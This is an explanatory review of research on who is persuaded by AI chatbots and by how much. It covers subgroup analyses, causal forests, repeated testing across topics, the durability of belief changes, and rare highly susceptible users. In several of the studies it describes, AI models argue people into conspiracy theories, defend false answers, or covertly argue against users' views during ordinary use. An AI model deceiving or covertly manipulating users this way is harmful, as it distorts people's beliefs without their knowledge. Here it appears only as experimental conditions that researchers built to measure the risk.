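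Du and Li applied their method to an experiment in which 2,200 people received either vocabulary or mathematics training and then took a vocabulary test. Using half the participants, they showed with 90% confidence that the vocabulary training raised the scores of at least a fifth of people by a point or more. With the Wilcoxon statistic, they could show this for only a tenth. Subtracting each person's score on an earlier test raised the lower limit on the median effect from −3 points to −1, but that was still too low to show that most people gained. Using all 2,200 participants changed the results very little, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from not knowing how each person would have scored after the other training, which a larger sample cannot reveal.

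## Which measured characteristics predict who moves

The previous section put bounds on how many people a chatbot moved, but not who they were. To learn what kind of person moves furthest, researchers compare average effects between groups that differ in a measured characteristic, such as age, education or trust in AI. Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor so far, while age and political views predict little. Even trust explains only a small part of how much people could plausibly differ in how far they move.

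### Comparing two groups takes many more people

A subgroup effect is the average treatment effect among people who share a measured characteristic. The effect for women, for example, is the average rating of treated women minus that of women in the control group. The difference between two subgroup effects is called an interaction. Analysts usually estimate it with a regression:

final rating = a + b × treated + c × trust + d × treated × trust

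Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for controls. The effect on someone with a given level of trust is b + d × trust, so the interaction term d is how many points the effect grows with each step of trust. The term c accounts for any tendency of trusting people to give higher or lower ratings without persuasion.

Interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. Each half of a sample gives a less precise estimate than the whole, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. With two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. The table assumes an 80% chance of detection and a standard deviation of 10 points after adjusting for first ratings.

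| What the study should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 4 points | 200 |
| Effects of 6 and 2 points in two equal groups | 800 |
| Effects of 5 and 3 points in two equal groups | 3,100 |
| An effect of 7.6 points in a tenth of people and 3.6 in the rest | 2,200 |

In the second experiment in *Just the facts*, a typical case, 336 people talked with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed, and 203 chatted about an unrelated topic. Belief fell about 13 points more (± 3.4) in the first group. This effect was 8.3 points larger (± 5.6) for women than for men. It was a third smaller among people who called the theory very important to their worldview (9.8 points against 14.7). That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.112), but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

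Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. If the true difference between two groups is 2 points and a study has 800 people, the result will be statistically significant only about 29% of the time, and the significant estimates will average 3.7 points, nearly double the true difference.

Testing many characteristics makes false positives more likely. *Just the facts* reports tests of at least eleven possible predictors in its second experiment. If none of eleven independent characteristics mattered, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0045. Repeating a study is a better safeguard. The gender difference passes the corrected threshold (p = 0.003), but it did not appear in the paper's first experiment or in either of the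 2024 experiments.

Ranking groups by their estimated effects creates a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone by exactly 4 points, and an analyst divides 400 people into ten groups of 40. By chance alone, the top-ranked group will appear to move about 9 points on average, and the bottom group about 1 point in the wrong direction. A campaign that targeted the top group would still move its members by only 4 points.

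### How a causal forest finds groups

Testing one characteristic at a time can miss combinations, such as young people who also distrust AI. A causal forest searches for such groups automatically, using many decision trees. Each tree starts with a random part of the sample and tries dividing it in many ways, for example at different ages or levels of trust. It keeps the division that best separates people with large effects from people with small ones. In simplified form, each possible division gets a score:

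score = share in group 1 × share in group 2 × (difference in effects)²

Each possible split is scored by multiplying the two groups' shares of the sample by the squared difference in their effects. If the effect differs by 6 points between people above and below the median level of trust, splitting there scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 36 = 9. If it differs by 1 point between people above and below the median age, that split scores only 0.25. The tree therefore splits on trust, then repeats the search within each group until the groups are too small to split. For the same difference in effects, even splits score higher. Separating 5% of people from the rest would score 9 only if their effect were about 14 points larger than everyone else's, so forests can miss a small, very susceptible group.

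Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates it, as with the ten groups above. If a study of 800 people were divided in 20 meaningless ways, the largest difference would typically be about 3 points. Causal forests therefore usually split each tree's data in half, using one half to choose the groups and the other to estimate the effects within them, because chance patterns that shaped the groups don't carry over to the second half.

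The forest predicts the effect for a particular person by comparing treated and control participants, giving more weight to those who more often land in the same final group as that person across thousands of trees. For people who were in the study, it uses only trees built without their data.

A common test for heterogeneity checks whether the gap between treated and control participants is wider among people with larger predicted effects, as it should be if the forest has found real differences. The analyst estimates how much the gap grows for each extra point of predicted effect. A slope clearly above 0 is evidence that effects vary with the measured characteristics, and a slope of 1 means the predictions are about right. A slope near 0 means the predictions are of little or no use, but people may still respond differently because of characteristics nobody measured.

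### The pooled conspiracy experiments

Costello and colleagues ran a causal forest on their four 2026 conspiracy experiments, using only conversations in which the AI argued for the side it had been told to take. They found clear evidence that the effect varied between participants (p < 0.001). The estimated effect was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest to move.

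These figures are larger than the effect of any single conversation because they combine two directions of persuasion. The experiments had no control group, so the forest compared people the AI argued into a theory with similar people it argued out of one. A gap of 39 points could mean that the AI can raise a certain kind of person's belief by 20 points or lower it by 19, or that it can raise it by 5 or lower it by 34. The average over the two directions ranges from about 9 to 20 points per conversation.

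As with the average changes discussed earlier, the missing control group is a problem only for results that appear when the AI argues for one side but not the other. Women's belief fell 4.1 points more than men's when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, but there was no clear difference when it argued in favor. Women may be easier to talk out of a conspiracy theory, or their ratings may have been more likely to fall even without the AI's arguments.

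The range also mixes differences between people with differences between AIs, because the forest could use the study and the AI model as well as personal characteristics. The average gap varied widely across studies and models. Each figure below is the sum of the published averages for the two directions. For Study 3, the pro-conspiracy average covers only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions.

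| AI that participants talked to | Average gap | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments (Study 3) | about 19 points | 20% |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | 25 | 20% |
| GPT-4o retrained without safeguards (Study 1) | 26 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 (Study 4) | 39–41 | 24% |

The remaining participants talked to GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories. Sorting people only by the AI they talked to would put the bottom quarter near 20 points and the top quarter near 40, almost the same as the forest's range of 17.5 to 39.1. Topics differed nearly as much, from 18.3 points for the Area 51 cover-up to 38.7 for 9/11. Much of the forest's range may therefore reflect the AI or the topic rather than participants' personal characteristics.

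Each standard deviation of trust in AI, measured within each study, added 5.4 points to the gap. Frequent AI users were harder to move (−4.2 points), as were more educated people, though only slightly (−1.6 points, p = 0.042). Political identification, conservatism, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with movement.

*Just the facts* supports the result for trust with experiments that did have control groups. Across 2,594 people in three experiments, the AI lowered conspiracy belief by an extra 2.1 points for each step of trust on a seven-point scale. If trust varied about as much as in the 2026 experiments, that is roughly 3.4 points per standard deviation, close to the 2.7 points implied by halving 5.4. Trust helped the AI but was not essential, since people one standard deviation below average in trust still moved 10.7 points. The estimate for education was in the same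 direction as in the forest, again with borderline evidence (−2.6 points per standard deviation, p = 0.056), and age and party again showed no reliable difference.

### Voters in Canada and Poland

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, 2025) also used causal forests to analyze experiments run before the Canadian and Polish elections. In each country, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates. The forests used 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, including age, income, political views and trust in AI. The researchers built the forests on one part of the data and estimated effects on another, changing one characteristic at a time while holding the rest at their median values.

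In Canada, trust in AI was the most important characteristic, and people who trusted AI more moved further. In Poland, age was the most important, and effects were smaller among older people. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, and the rankings deserve caution. The researchers measured importance by how often, and how early, the trees divided people on a characteristic, and called a characteristic important if it scored above the average. At least one characteristic nearly always does, even when effects don't vary at all. Age may also have an advantage because the trees can divide people by age at dozens of points, but by a yes/no characteristic at only one.

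The samples were also small for this purpose. The Canadian forest analysis used about 766 people, whose candidate preferences differed by 10 points depending on which candidate the AI supported, a figure that also combines both directions of persuasion. Even the full sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference between two equal-sized groups only if it was about 7 points or more. The Canadian result for trust still deserves serious consideration because it matches the conspiracy experiments, while the Polish result for age does not match them.

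### Trust, careful thinking and expertise

Not every study finds that trust predicts persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which tested a 15-minute AI literacy exercise, found that neither trust in AI nor AI literacy predicted how far people were persuaded. Comparing more and less trusting people also can't show whether raising someone's trust would make them easier to persuade, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

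Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, randomly assigned the AI's track record. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first experiment, they learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the assistant argued against the participant's answer. Assistants that had been right every time until then persuaded participants 95% of the time, compared with 80% for those that had been right half the time and 61% for those that had never been right. A good record therefore made the AI more persuasive, at least when people could see the record. In a later experiment without feedback, assistants that had always been wrong were no less persuasive than assistants that had always been right.

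Jones and colleagues also looked for personal traits that predicted persuasion, using a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion in three of their four experiments. Only one of its ten subscales clearly predicted the results. People with a higher need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. The assistant's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. The p-value for that result rose from 0.005 to 0.054 after correcting for ten tests, but the corresponding result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009).

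People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate initial answers, but they were no harder to persuade. Confidence in the particular answer mattered much more. When the AI argued against a correct answer, its predicted success rate was 82% among people who were 50% confident and 60% among those who were 90% confident.

The result for need for cognition has some weaknesses. Participants completed the questionnaire after the conversations, so winning or losing several arguments might have affected how they described themselves. There was also no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so people low in need for cognition may change their answers more often with or without it.

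Careful thinkers sometimes change their beliefs more than other people do. In a reanalysis of the first 2024 conspiracy experiment, *Just the facts* found that the AI lowered belief by an extra 3.7 points for each standard deviation of actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. Here, too, participants answered the questions measuring the trait after the conversation, about 12 days later. The experiments measured different traits and used different arguments. The conspiracy AI mostly had good evidence for its claims, while the assistants in the other experiments often defended false answers. Careful thinking may make people more responsive to good evidence without making them easier to persuade in general.

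### The case that people respond alike

Before AI persuasion studies became common, the political scientist Alexander Coppock and several co-authors argued that different groups usually respond to persuasion in much the same way. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans with repeats on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for a total of 101,745 responses. The average effects were similar even though the samples were quite different, so either people respond alike or they respond differently for reasons unrelated to who joins an online marketplace.

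To decide between these explanations, the researchers compared 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. If Republicans really responded more strongly than others to a certain message, they should have done so in both versions of the experiment. The groups with larger effects in one version mostly did not have larger effects in the other, and most subgroup effects were close to the study's overall average. This favors the view that people respond alike, although noise in small groups would also change which groups had the larger effects. The researchers acknowledge that larger samples would reveal differences, but argue that differences can't be very big if it takes such large samples to detect them.

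In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 adverts from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The experiments used the same design over 29 weeks, and the control group saw a car insurance advert. The campaign adverts shifted candidates' favorability by an average of 0.05 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a 0–100 slider. The average effect was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people inside and outside closely contested states.

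The evidence for equal effects is less clear when the adverts are considered separately. Across combinations of advert, party and type of state, the true effects on favorability had an estimated standard deviation of 0.15, and a test rejected equal effects (p = 0.0002). That standard deviation is small in absolute terms, about 4 slider points, but three times the average effect. If these effects followed a bell curve, more than a third of the combinations would have moved people the wrong way. For vote choice, the paper reported no sign of varying effects (p = 0.96), but *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects the p-value to 0.0961. The corrected result still doesn't reject equal effects, but it supports them much less than the misprint suggested.

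Coppock (2021) generalizes these findings in the book draft *Persuasion in Parallel*, claiming that people from opposing groups move in the same direction by about the same amount when they receive the same information. For example, an argument for immigration slightly raises support for it among both opponents and supporters, so the two groups continue to disagree. Coppock presents this mainly as evidence against the theory that challenging people's views makes them hold those views more strongly.

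### What equal averages leave open

*Persuasion in Parallel* makes a claim about average effects within groups, which can be equal even when individuals respond very differently. In the concentrated population from earlier sections, 10% of people move 40 points and nobody else moves. If those movers include 10% each of Democrats, Republicans, the young and the old, the average effect in every group is 4 points, so the groups move in parallel.

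The variation in individual effects has two parts:

total variance = variance between subgroup averages + average variance within subgroups

Comparing subgroups shows only the variation in effects that measured characteristics predict. Even trust in AI, the most consistent predictor, may explain little of the total variation. If individual effects had a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the concentrated population, a trait that changed the effect by 3.4 points for each standard deviation of the trait would explain about 8% of the variance.

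Coppock and his co-authors have discussed these hidden moderators, unmeasured characteristics that make some people respond more than others. In the 2018 paper, they write that they doubt effects vary much across unmeasured traits, because they found so little variation across the traits they measured. In the paper on adverts, Coppock and colleagues are more cautious, declining to claim that effects are completely equal because later research could always find an unmeasured source of variation. They had not measured personality or need for cognition, because they spent their budget on many short surveys instead of fewer long ones. Need for cognition later predicted resistance to the AI assistants.

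The skeptical argument works only if hidden traits are closely related to the measured ones. Suppose a tenth of people are very persuadable, including 12% of graduates and 8% of everyone else. The average effects would then be 4.8 points for graduates and 3.2 points for everyone else. If half the sample were graduates, a study would need about 8,400 people to detect that difference reliably, even with good first ratings. Finding no difference by education in a typical experiment is therefore only weak evidence that such people don't exist.

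### From adverts to AI conversations

The findings on political adverts seem to carry over to AI conversations for party, ideology and age, which have mostly been poor predictors there too. It is less clear that they carry over for other traits, because every viewer sees the same advert, while a chatbot responds to what each person writes and may give two people quite different arguments. Trust in AI also has no obvious equivalent for a television advert.

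This contrast may matter less than it seems. In *Just the facts*, a single message tailored to the participant's beliefs had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so most of the persuasion didn't depend on back-and-forth. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied substantially between studies, and suggested that the subject and the degree of interaction might explain the variation. Variation between studies doesn't show that people within a study differ, but it is a reason not to assume that results from adverts apply to chatbots.

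Some advertising studies find that effects differ between groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on mobilizing voters but affected particular subgroups differently.

The size of the average effect probably matters most for detecting differences in susceptibility. Suppose half the public always moves 1.5 times as far as the other half. If an advert moves people 1.2 points on average, the halves would differ by about half a point, and a study would need roughly 54,000 people to detect this. If an AI conversation moves people 13 points on average, the halves would differ by about 5 points, and fewer than 500 people would be enough. The advert experiments, with 34,000 people, could therefore have missed differences that would be obvious in a moderately large AI study.

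## Testing the same person more than once

Testing the same people several times can reveal that some tend to change their beliefs more than others, even if nobody knows why. Comparing subgroups can reveal such a difference only if it correlates with a measured trait. Repeated testing comes from medicine, where it works because patients can return to their earlier state between treatments. Beliefs don't reset like that, so persuasion researchers have to change the topic each time.

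### Why one comparison per patient is not enough

In a crossover trial, each patient takes a drug for one period and a placebo for another, in random order. This gives researchers an outcome with and without the drug for the same person. But the outcomes come from different times, and a patient may simply have had a better week on the drug. *Individual response to treatment* describes an asthma trial in which 24 of 32 patients did better on one drug than on another by a clinically relevant margin. Calling those 24 people "responders" assumes they would do better on the same drug again. As *Submitted for Your Consideration* explains, a crossover with only two periods can't separate lasting differences in response from other variation.

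The solution is to run the crossover twice on each patient, as Senn (2014), in *Mastering variation*, proposes in a thought experiment about a blood pressure drug. Each patient then has two drug–placebo differences, each made up of two parts:

difference = patient's lasting response + chance

If the chance parts are unrelated, the covariance between patients' first and second differences equals the variance of their lasting responses. A covariance of zero would mean that a patient who did unusually well on the drug the first time was no more likely than anyone else to do so again.

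Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, points out that an ordinary trial can't distinguish a painkiller that works for everyone 60% of the time from one that always works for 60% of people. Treating two headaches per person would tell them apart, assuming the two results are independent in the first case.

| | Works for everyone 60% of the time | Always works for 60% of people |
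|---|---|---|
| Works both times | 36% | 60% |
| Works once | 48% | 0% |
| Works neither time | 16% | 40% |

Senn describes a real trial in which 71 patients tried two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and 8 only to the lower one. Those eight are hard to explain if response is a fixed trait, because a higher dose should work at least as well. But if the two responses had been unrelated, only about 13 patients would have responded to both, so the patients probably differed in some stable way.

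That stable trait need not be the patient's response to the drug, since some patients may improve whatever they are given. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, call differences in patients' general state of health a main effect and differences in their response to treatment an interaction. To separate the two, a trial must repeat both the treatment and what it is compared with. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* gives each patient four blood pressure drugs, then repeats two of them, and describes such designs as surprisingly rare.

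Crossover trials are unsuitable for studying beliefs. Araujo and colleagues say that treatment effects generally have to be reversible, and *Response heterogeneity* warns that the effects of psychological therapies may not wash out between periods. Someone who has heard the case for a vaccine can't go back to not having heard it. Arguing the other way doesn't restore the original belief either. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, a correction left average belief almost 6 points below its starting level.

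### One person, several topics

Researchers can instead ask each person about several unrelated topics, and flip a coin for each topic to decide whether the person has a persuasive conversation about it or a neutral chat. Because the topics are unrelated, people don't have to forget one conversation before starting the next.

With two topics, A and B, this produces four groups: treated on both, treated only on A, treated only on B, and treated on neither. Let a and b be the ratings a person would give without persuasion, and τA and τB the chatbot's effects on that person. Ratings run in the direction the chatbot argues for. In each group, the researchers calculate C, the covariance across people between the final ratings on A and on B. The groups differ in which effects are part of the ratings:

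- C(control, control) = Cov(a, b)
- C(treated, control) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(τA, b)
- C(control, treated) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, τB)
- C(treated, treated) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(τA, b) + Cov(a, τB) + Cov(τA, τB)

Subtracting the two middle lines from the last one and adding back the first removes everything except the covariance between a person's two effects:

Cov(τA, τB) = C(treated, treated) − C(treated, control) − C(control, treated) + C(control, control)

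If the four covariances are 160, 120, 120 and 105, the result is 160 − 120 − 120 + 105 = 25. If each person's effect is the sum of the topic's average effect, the person's stable susceptibility and a remainder that is uncorrelated across topics, then 25 is the variance of susceptibility, and its standard deviation is 5 points. With an average effect of 10 points, a person one standard deviation above average in susceptibility would typically move 15 points, and a person one standard deviation below would typically move 5.

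Two shortcuts give the wrong standard deviation. Using only people treated on both topics would give 12.6 points (the square root of 160), because some people give high ratings on everything. Subtracting only the covariance for untreated people would still give 7.4 points, because in this example people who would have given high ratings anyway also shift more when treated.

This calculation needs a lot of data. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points for ratings and 12 points for the chatbot's effects. Detecting a stable part of 5 points would then take roughly 100,000 people with two topics each. If adjusting for first ratings reduced the standard deviation without persuasion to 10 points, it would take about 6,000 people. Using five topics per person as well would reduce that to roughly 600, because five topics form ten pairs.

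### When the calculation misleads

The derivation assumes that a conversation about one topic doesn't affect the next. If a chatbot persuades someone on taxes, they may trust it more and therefore move further on immigration, which would look like they had been more susceptible from the start. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's track record carried over to later questions only when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Telling participants between topics that the AI has misled them could have the same effect, which is a reason to wait until after the last topic to tell them.

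The average shift also needs to be similar across topics. If a chatbot moves the average person 20 points on one topic and 2 on another, someone who always moves twice as far is 20 points above average on the first topic but only 2 above on the second. The covariance then no longer describes a typical topic. People who already agree with the chatbot on every topic could also seem hard to persuade, because they start near the end of the slider and have little room to move.

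Even a perfect estimate of how much people vary in susceptibility misses large shifts specific to one person on one topic. In the concentrated population from earlier sections, 10% of people move 40 points and nobody else moves. If the same 10% move on every topic, the covariance between topics is 144 and the standard deviation of susceptibility is 12 points. If everyone instead has a separate one-in-ten chance of moving on each topic, the covariance is zero, although the distribution of shifts on any single topic is the same. In this second case, about 65% of people would move 40 points on at least one of ten topics, and a campaign couldn't find them by looking for gullible people.

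If the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 5 points, the result would be in between, with those differences accounting for about 17% of the variance in this population (25 out of 144). If the chatbot moved someone 40 points on one topic, the best linear prediction for the next topic would be a move of only about 10 points.

The standard deviation also doesn't determine how susceptibility is distributed. A standard deviation of five points could mean that people differ along a bell curve, or that 2% of people move about 36 points further than everyone else on every topic. Testing each person on three or more topics would also let researchers estimate how lopsided the distribution is, but they would need many more people.

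### An older idea in psychology

In *Personality and Persuasibility* (1959), the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Irving Janis argued that some people are easier to persuade than others, regardless of the topic. Some of their evidence came from students who read messages on several unrelated topics. Those who changed their opinion on one topic tended to change it on others too, but the correlations were mostly weak.

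If most of the variation in effects were specific to the topic, a person's shifts on different topics would be only weakly correlated. A weak correlation could also arise without any general persuadability, because some people change their answers more than others whether or not anyone tries to persuade them. To rule this out, a study would need to measure the same people on topics where no one tried to persuade them.

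### The two largest AI experiments

The 2025 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues contains 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, or about 1.8 per person. In three experiments, British adults either discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models or were in a control group with no persuasive conversation. The effect averaged 9.4 points across the persuasive conditions. It was 15.9 points for the combination of model, training and instructions expected to be most persuasive, and 26.1 points with that combination among participants who disagreed at the start.

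The analysis compares average effects and adjusts for initial attitudes. None of its 170 supplementary tables is about how much effects varied from person to person. Hackenburg and colleagues draw an indirect conclusion about this variation from personalization, which involved giving the model information about the participant, such as initial attitude, age or party. Personalization added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. They argue that it depends on people differing in how they respond to different messages, so the small gain supports theories in which effects vary little.

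Their argument applies only when different messages work best for different people, because that is when personalization helps. If the movers in the concentrated population moved 40 points whatever the chatbot said, effects would vary widely between people, but personalization would not help.

The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues is much better suited to the question. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, about four each, and discussed a different policy in every session of a given experiment. Each time they arrived, the platform randomly assigned them to an AI, a human persuader or a neutral chat. The AI's average effect was 13.9 points, while human persuaders' average effects ranged from 4.7 for ordinary survey participants to 9.7 for elite debaters who had practised against the AI. The fourth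 experiment, on donations to charity, had only one session per person, so it can't be used to compare the same person's responses across sessions.

The statistical model in the first three experiments was

final attitude = first attitude + issue + type of persuader + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual participant

The last term lets some participants end higher than others on every issue, by the same amount whether they talked with a persuader or had a neutral chat. Araujo and his co-authors would call this a main effect without an interaction. The model therefore assumes that the four covariances are equal, which makes the estimated variance of susceptibility zero whatever the data. Letting the AI's effect also vary between participants would remove this assumption. In the example above, such a model would fit 105, 120, 120 and 160 exactly.

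Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much human persuaders differ in skill, and the typical spread within a class of persuaders was only 0.7 points. They did not publish a corresponding figure for the people being persuaded, and no reanalysis seems to have provided one by late 2026.

The data needed to do this are public and probably sufficient. The main limit on precision is that few people had two neutral chats, which made up only 13% of conversations in the first two experiments. If the share was the same in the third experiment, and ratings varied as much as in the adjusted example above, an analyst could detect a stable standard deviation of about 5 points. The analyst would have to leave out pairs of conversations about the same policy, which exist because some participants discussed a policy in more than one experiment. The result would apply to people willing to come back for several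 sessions, who may not be typical.

*Talk2AI* (2026) could also help, as it links more than 30,000 messages from conversations over several waves to participants' psychological profiles and to measures of persuasion after each session. To separate susceptibility to persuasion from a habit of changing one's mind, researchers would also need the same people's ratings on topics on which nobody tried to persuade them.

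### Whose changes last

Individuals can also differ in how long a change lasts. In the 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. The average effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one set of conversations (36% remained) and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another (42% remained). A static 200-word message initially had a smaller effect (6.1 points), but half of it remained after a month, when the message and the conversation had almost the same average effect.

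If about 40% of an average effect remains, everyone may have kept 40% of their shift, or 40% of people may have kept all of it while the rest went back to where they would have been otherwise. The table compares these cases for an initial effect with a mean of 9 points and a standard deviation of 12. The second case assumes that people who moved a long way are no more likely to keep their shift than anyone else.

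| After a month | Everyone keeps 40% | 40% of people keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Standard deviation of effects | 4.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Average points kept per point of initial effect | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People who first moved 30 points | All still 12 points up | 40% still 30 points up, 60% back to zero |

A plot of lasting effects against initial ones would have the same slope whether everyone keeps 40% of their initial shift or 40% of people keep all of it and the rest keep none. The scatter around the line would differ. People who first moved 30 points would cluster around 12 in the first case and form two groups, one near 30 and one near zero, in the second.

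Individual follow-up ratings could show this pattern, but noise would blur it. Regression to the mean would also make people with large recorded shifts seem to lose more than they do. Comparing the treated and control groups at follow-up avoids this problem. For example, adjusted ratings in the control group might have a standard deviation of 15 points after a month, with effects unrelated to those ratings. The treated group's standard deviation would then be 15.7 points if everyone kept 40% of their initial effect, and 17.4 points if two fifths of people kept all of theirs.

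When the whole average shift persists, as it did for two months in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, there is little question about whether individuals kept their shifts. Some people could have lost theirs only if others had moved further since the conversation.

It matters more for the 2026 experiments, where much less of the effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An average of 1.9 points could reflect a small lasting shift in nearly everyone, or a lasting shift of 38 points in one person in twenty. Participants again rated every policy they had discussed, so researchers could check whether the same people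 kept their shifts on several policies, although such a small average effect would make any pattern hard to detect.

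## Rare and highly susceptible users

A chatbot could drastically change a few people's beliefs while barely changing the average. If 1 user in 1,000 moves 50 points and nobody else moves, the average rises by 0.05 points. Even with good baseline ratings, an experiment would need about 1.25 million people to detect that reliably. Most of the evidence about such users therefore comes from chatbots already in public use. Researchers can fairly easily count the users who show signs of trouble, but they can't easily tell whether the chatbot caused it.

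### How many people it takes to find one

A study may not include any highly susceptible users. If 1 person in 1,000 is highly susceptible, the chance that a sample of 1,000 people includes none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A study needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The rule of three runs the same calculation backwards. Suppose researchers look for people who moved 50 points and find none among n participants. The largest plausible share of such people, p, is the one that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nobody:

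(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 3,000 people in a study are highly susceptible, we can be 95% confident that such people make up at most about 0.1% of the population. A chatbot with 800 million users could still have up to about 800,000 of them.

Only people who had the persuasive conversation count toward n, so a study of 3,000 people with half of them in a control group can rule out only shares above 0.2%. The bounds described earlier are far too imprecise for groups this small.

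Researchers also have to distinguish susceptible users from people whose ratings changed through error. Careless answers are a bigger problem than ordinary rating noise, which, with a standard deviation of 12 points, would produce a false 50-point rise in fewer than one person in 60,000. If 2 people in 1,000 misread the slider the second time, they could outnumber the real cases two to one. A very large change in one participant is therefore weak evidence of susceptibility until researchers ask that person again.

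### Who is missing from the experiments

The rule of three assumes that participants are a random sample of users. People who are unwell, isolated or absorbed in a private theory may be less likely to sign up for paid surveys. If highly susceptible users are a fifth as likely as others to take part, finding none among 3,000 participants means they could still be as much as 0.5% of users.

Screening removes more of them. The 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, left out anyone already firmly committed to a theory.

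Sessions are also short, and the researchers usually choose the topic. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the model argued for a position set in advance. Someone whose beliefs would shift only after weeks of talking about their own supposed discovery would look normal in a ten-turn chat about housing policy.

Small effects could also add up over repeated use. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary use, without instructions to persuade, had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but it notes that people use the same assistant repeatedly. A shift of half a point per conversation would reach 50 points after 100 conversations if none of it faded. An experiment with one conversation per person would need about 12,500 people to detect a half-point shift, even if everyone shifted by that amount.

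### The eight-week field experiment

The field experiment of November 2026 deals with some of these problems by following people through eight weeks of ordinary use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

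On a slider with a standard deviation of 25 points, those effects would be about 0.9 points and 9 points. If the three groups were equal in size and people's first and last attitudes correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The true average effect of covert persuasion could therefore be as high as 0.085 standard deviations, or about 2 points. The table compares this limit with four possible minorities, assuming everyone else's attitudes did not change.

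| Who moves | Average effect | In standard deviations | Compatible with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% move 40 points | 4 points | 0.16 | No |
| 5% move 50 points | 2.5 points | 0.10 | Probably not |
| 1% move 50 points | 0.5 points | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.1% move 50 points | 0.05 points | 0.002 | Yes |

The near-zero average therefore rules out the concentrated population from earlier sections, but it can't rule out a very large effect on one person in a hundred. It rules out even less if some people moved away from the chatbot's position. If 10% moved 40 points toward that position and 8% moved 40 points away, the average would be 0.8 points, almost exactly the observed effect, though such close cancellation would be quite a coincidence.

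Comparing the spread of attitudes would help somewhat. Under the same assumptions, and if the effects are unrelated to people's other changes, a 5% minority moving 50 points would raise the adjusted standard deviation from 15 to 18.5, which should be detectable with groups of about 1,050 people. A 1% minority would raise it to 15.8, which is borderline, and a 0.1% minority would raise it to 15.1, which is too small an increase to detect. A group of 1,050 would also have a 35% chance of containing nobody from the 0.1% minority.

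The average effect could also be small because the topic seldom came up. If only a tenth of users discussed the policy with the chatbot, an overall effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 on those who did, about the same as the openly persuasive conversation. This would still be consistent with Kalla's conclusion that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into persuasive conversations. But that reasoning is not very reassuring about people who raise one subject with a chatbot every day, since they are exposed often.

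### Rates of warning signs in public use

AI companies can look for such people in far larger populations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated and driven state). It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. To detect these users, OpenAI used written descriptions of warning signs that outside clinicians had reviewed. The post doesn't report how many conversations OpenAI analysed or how often the detection was wrong.

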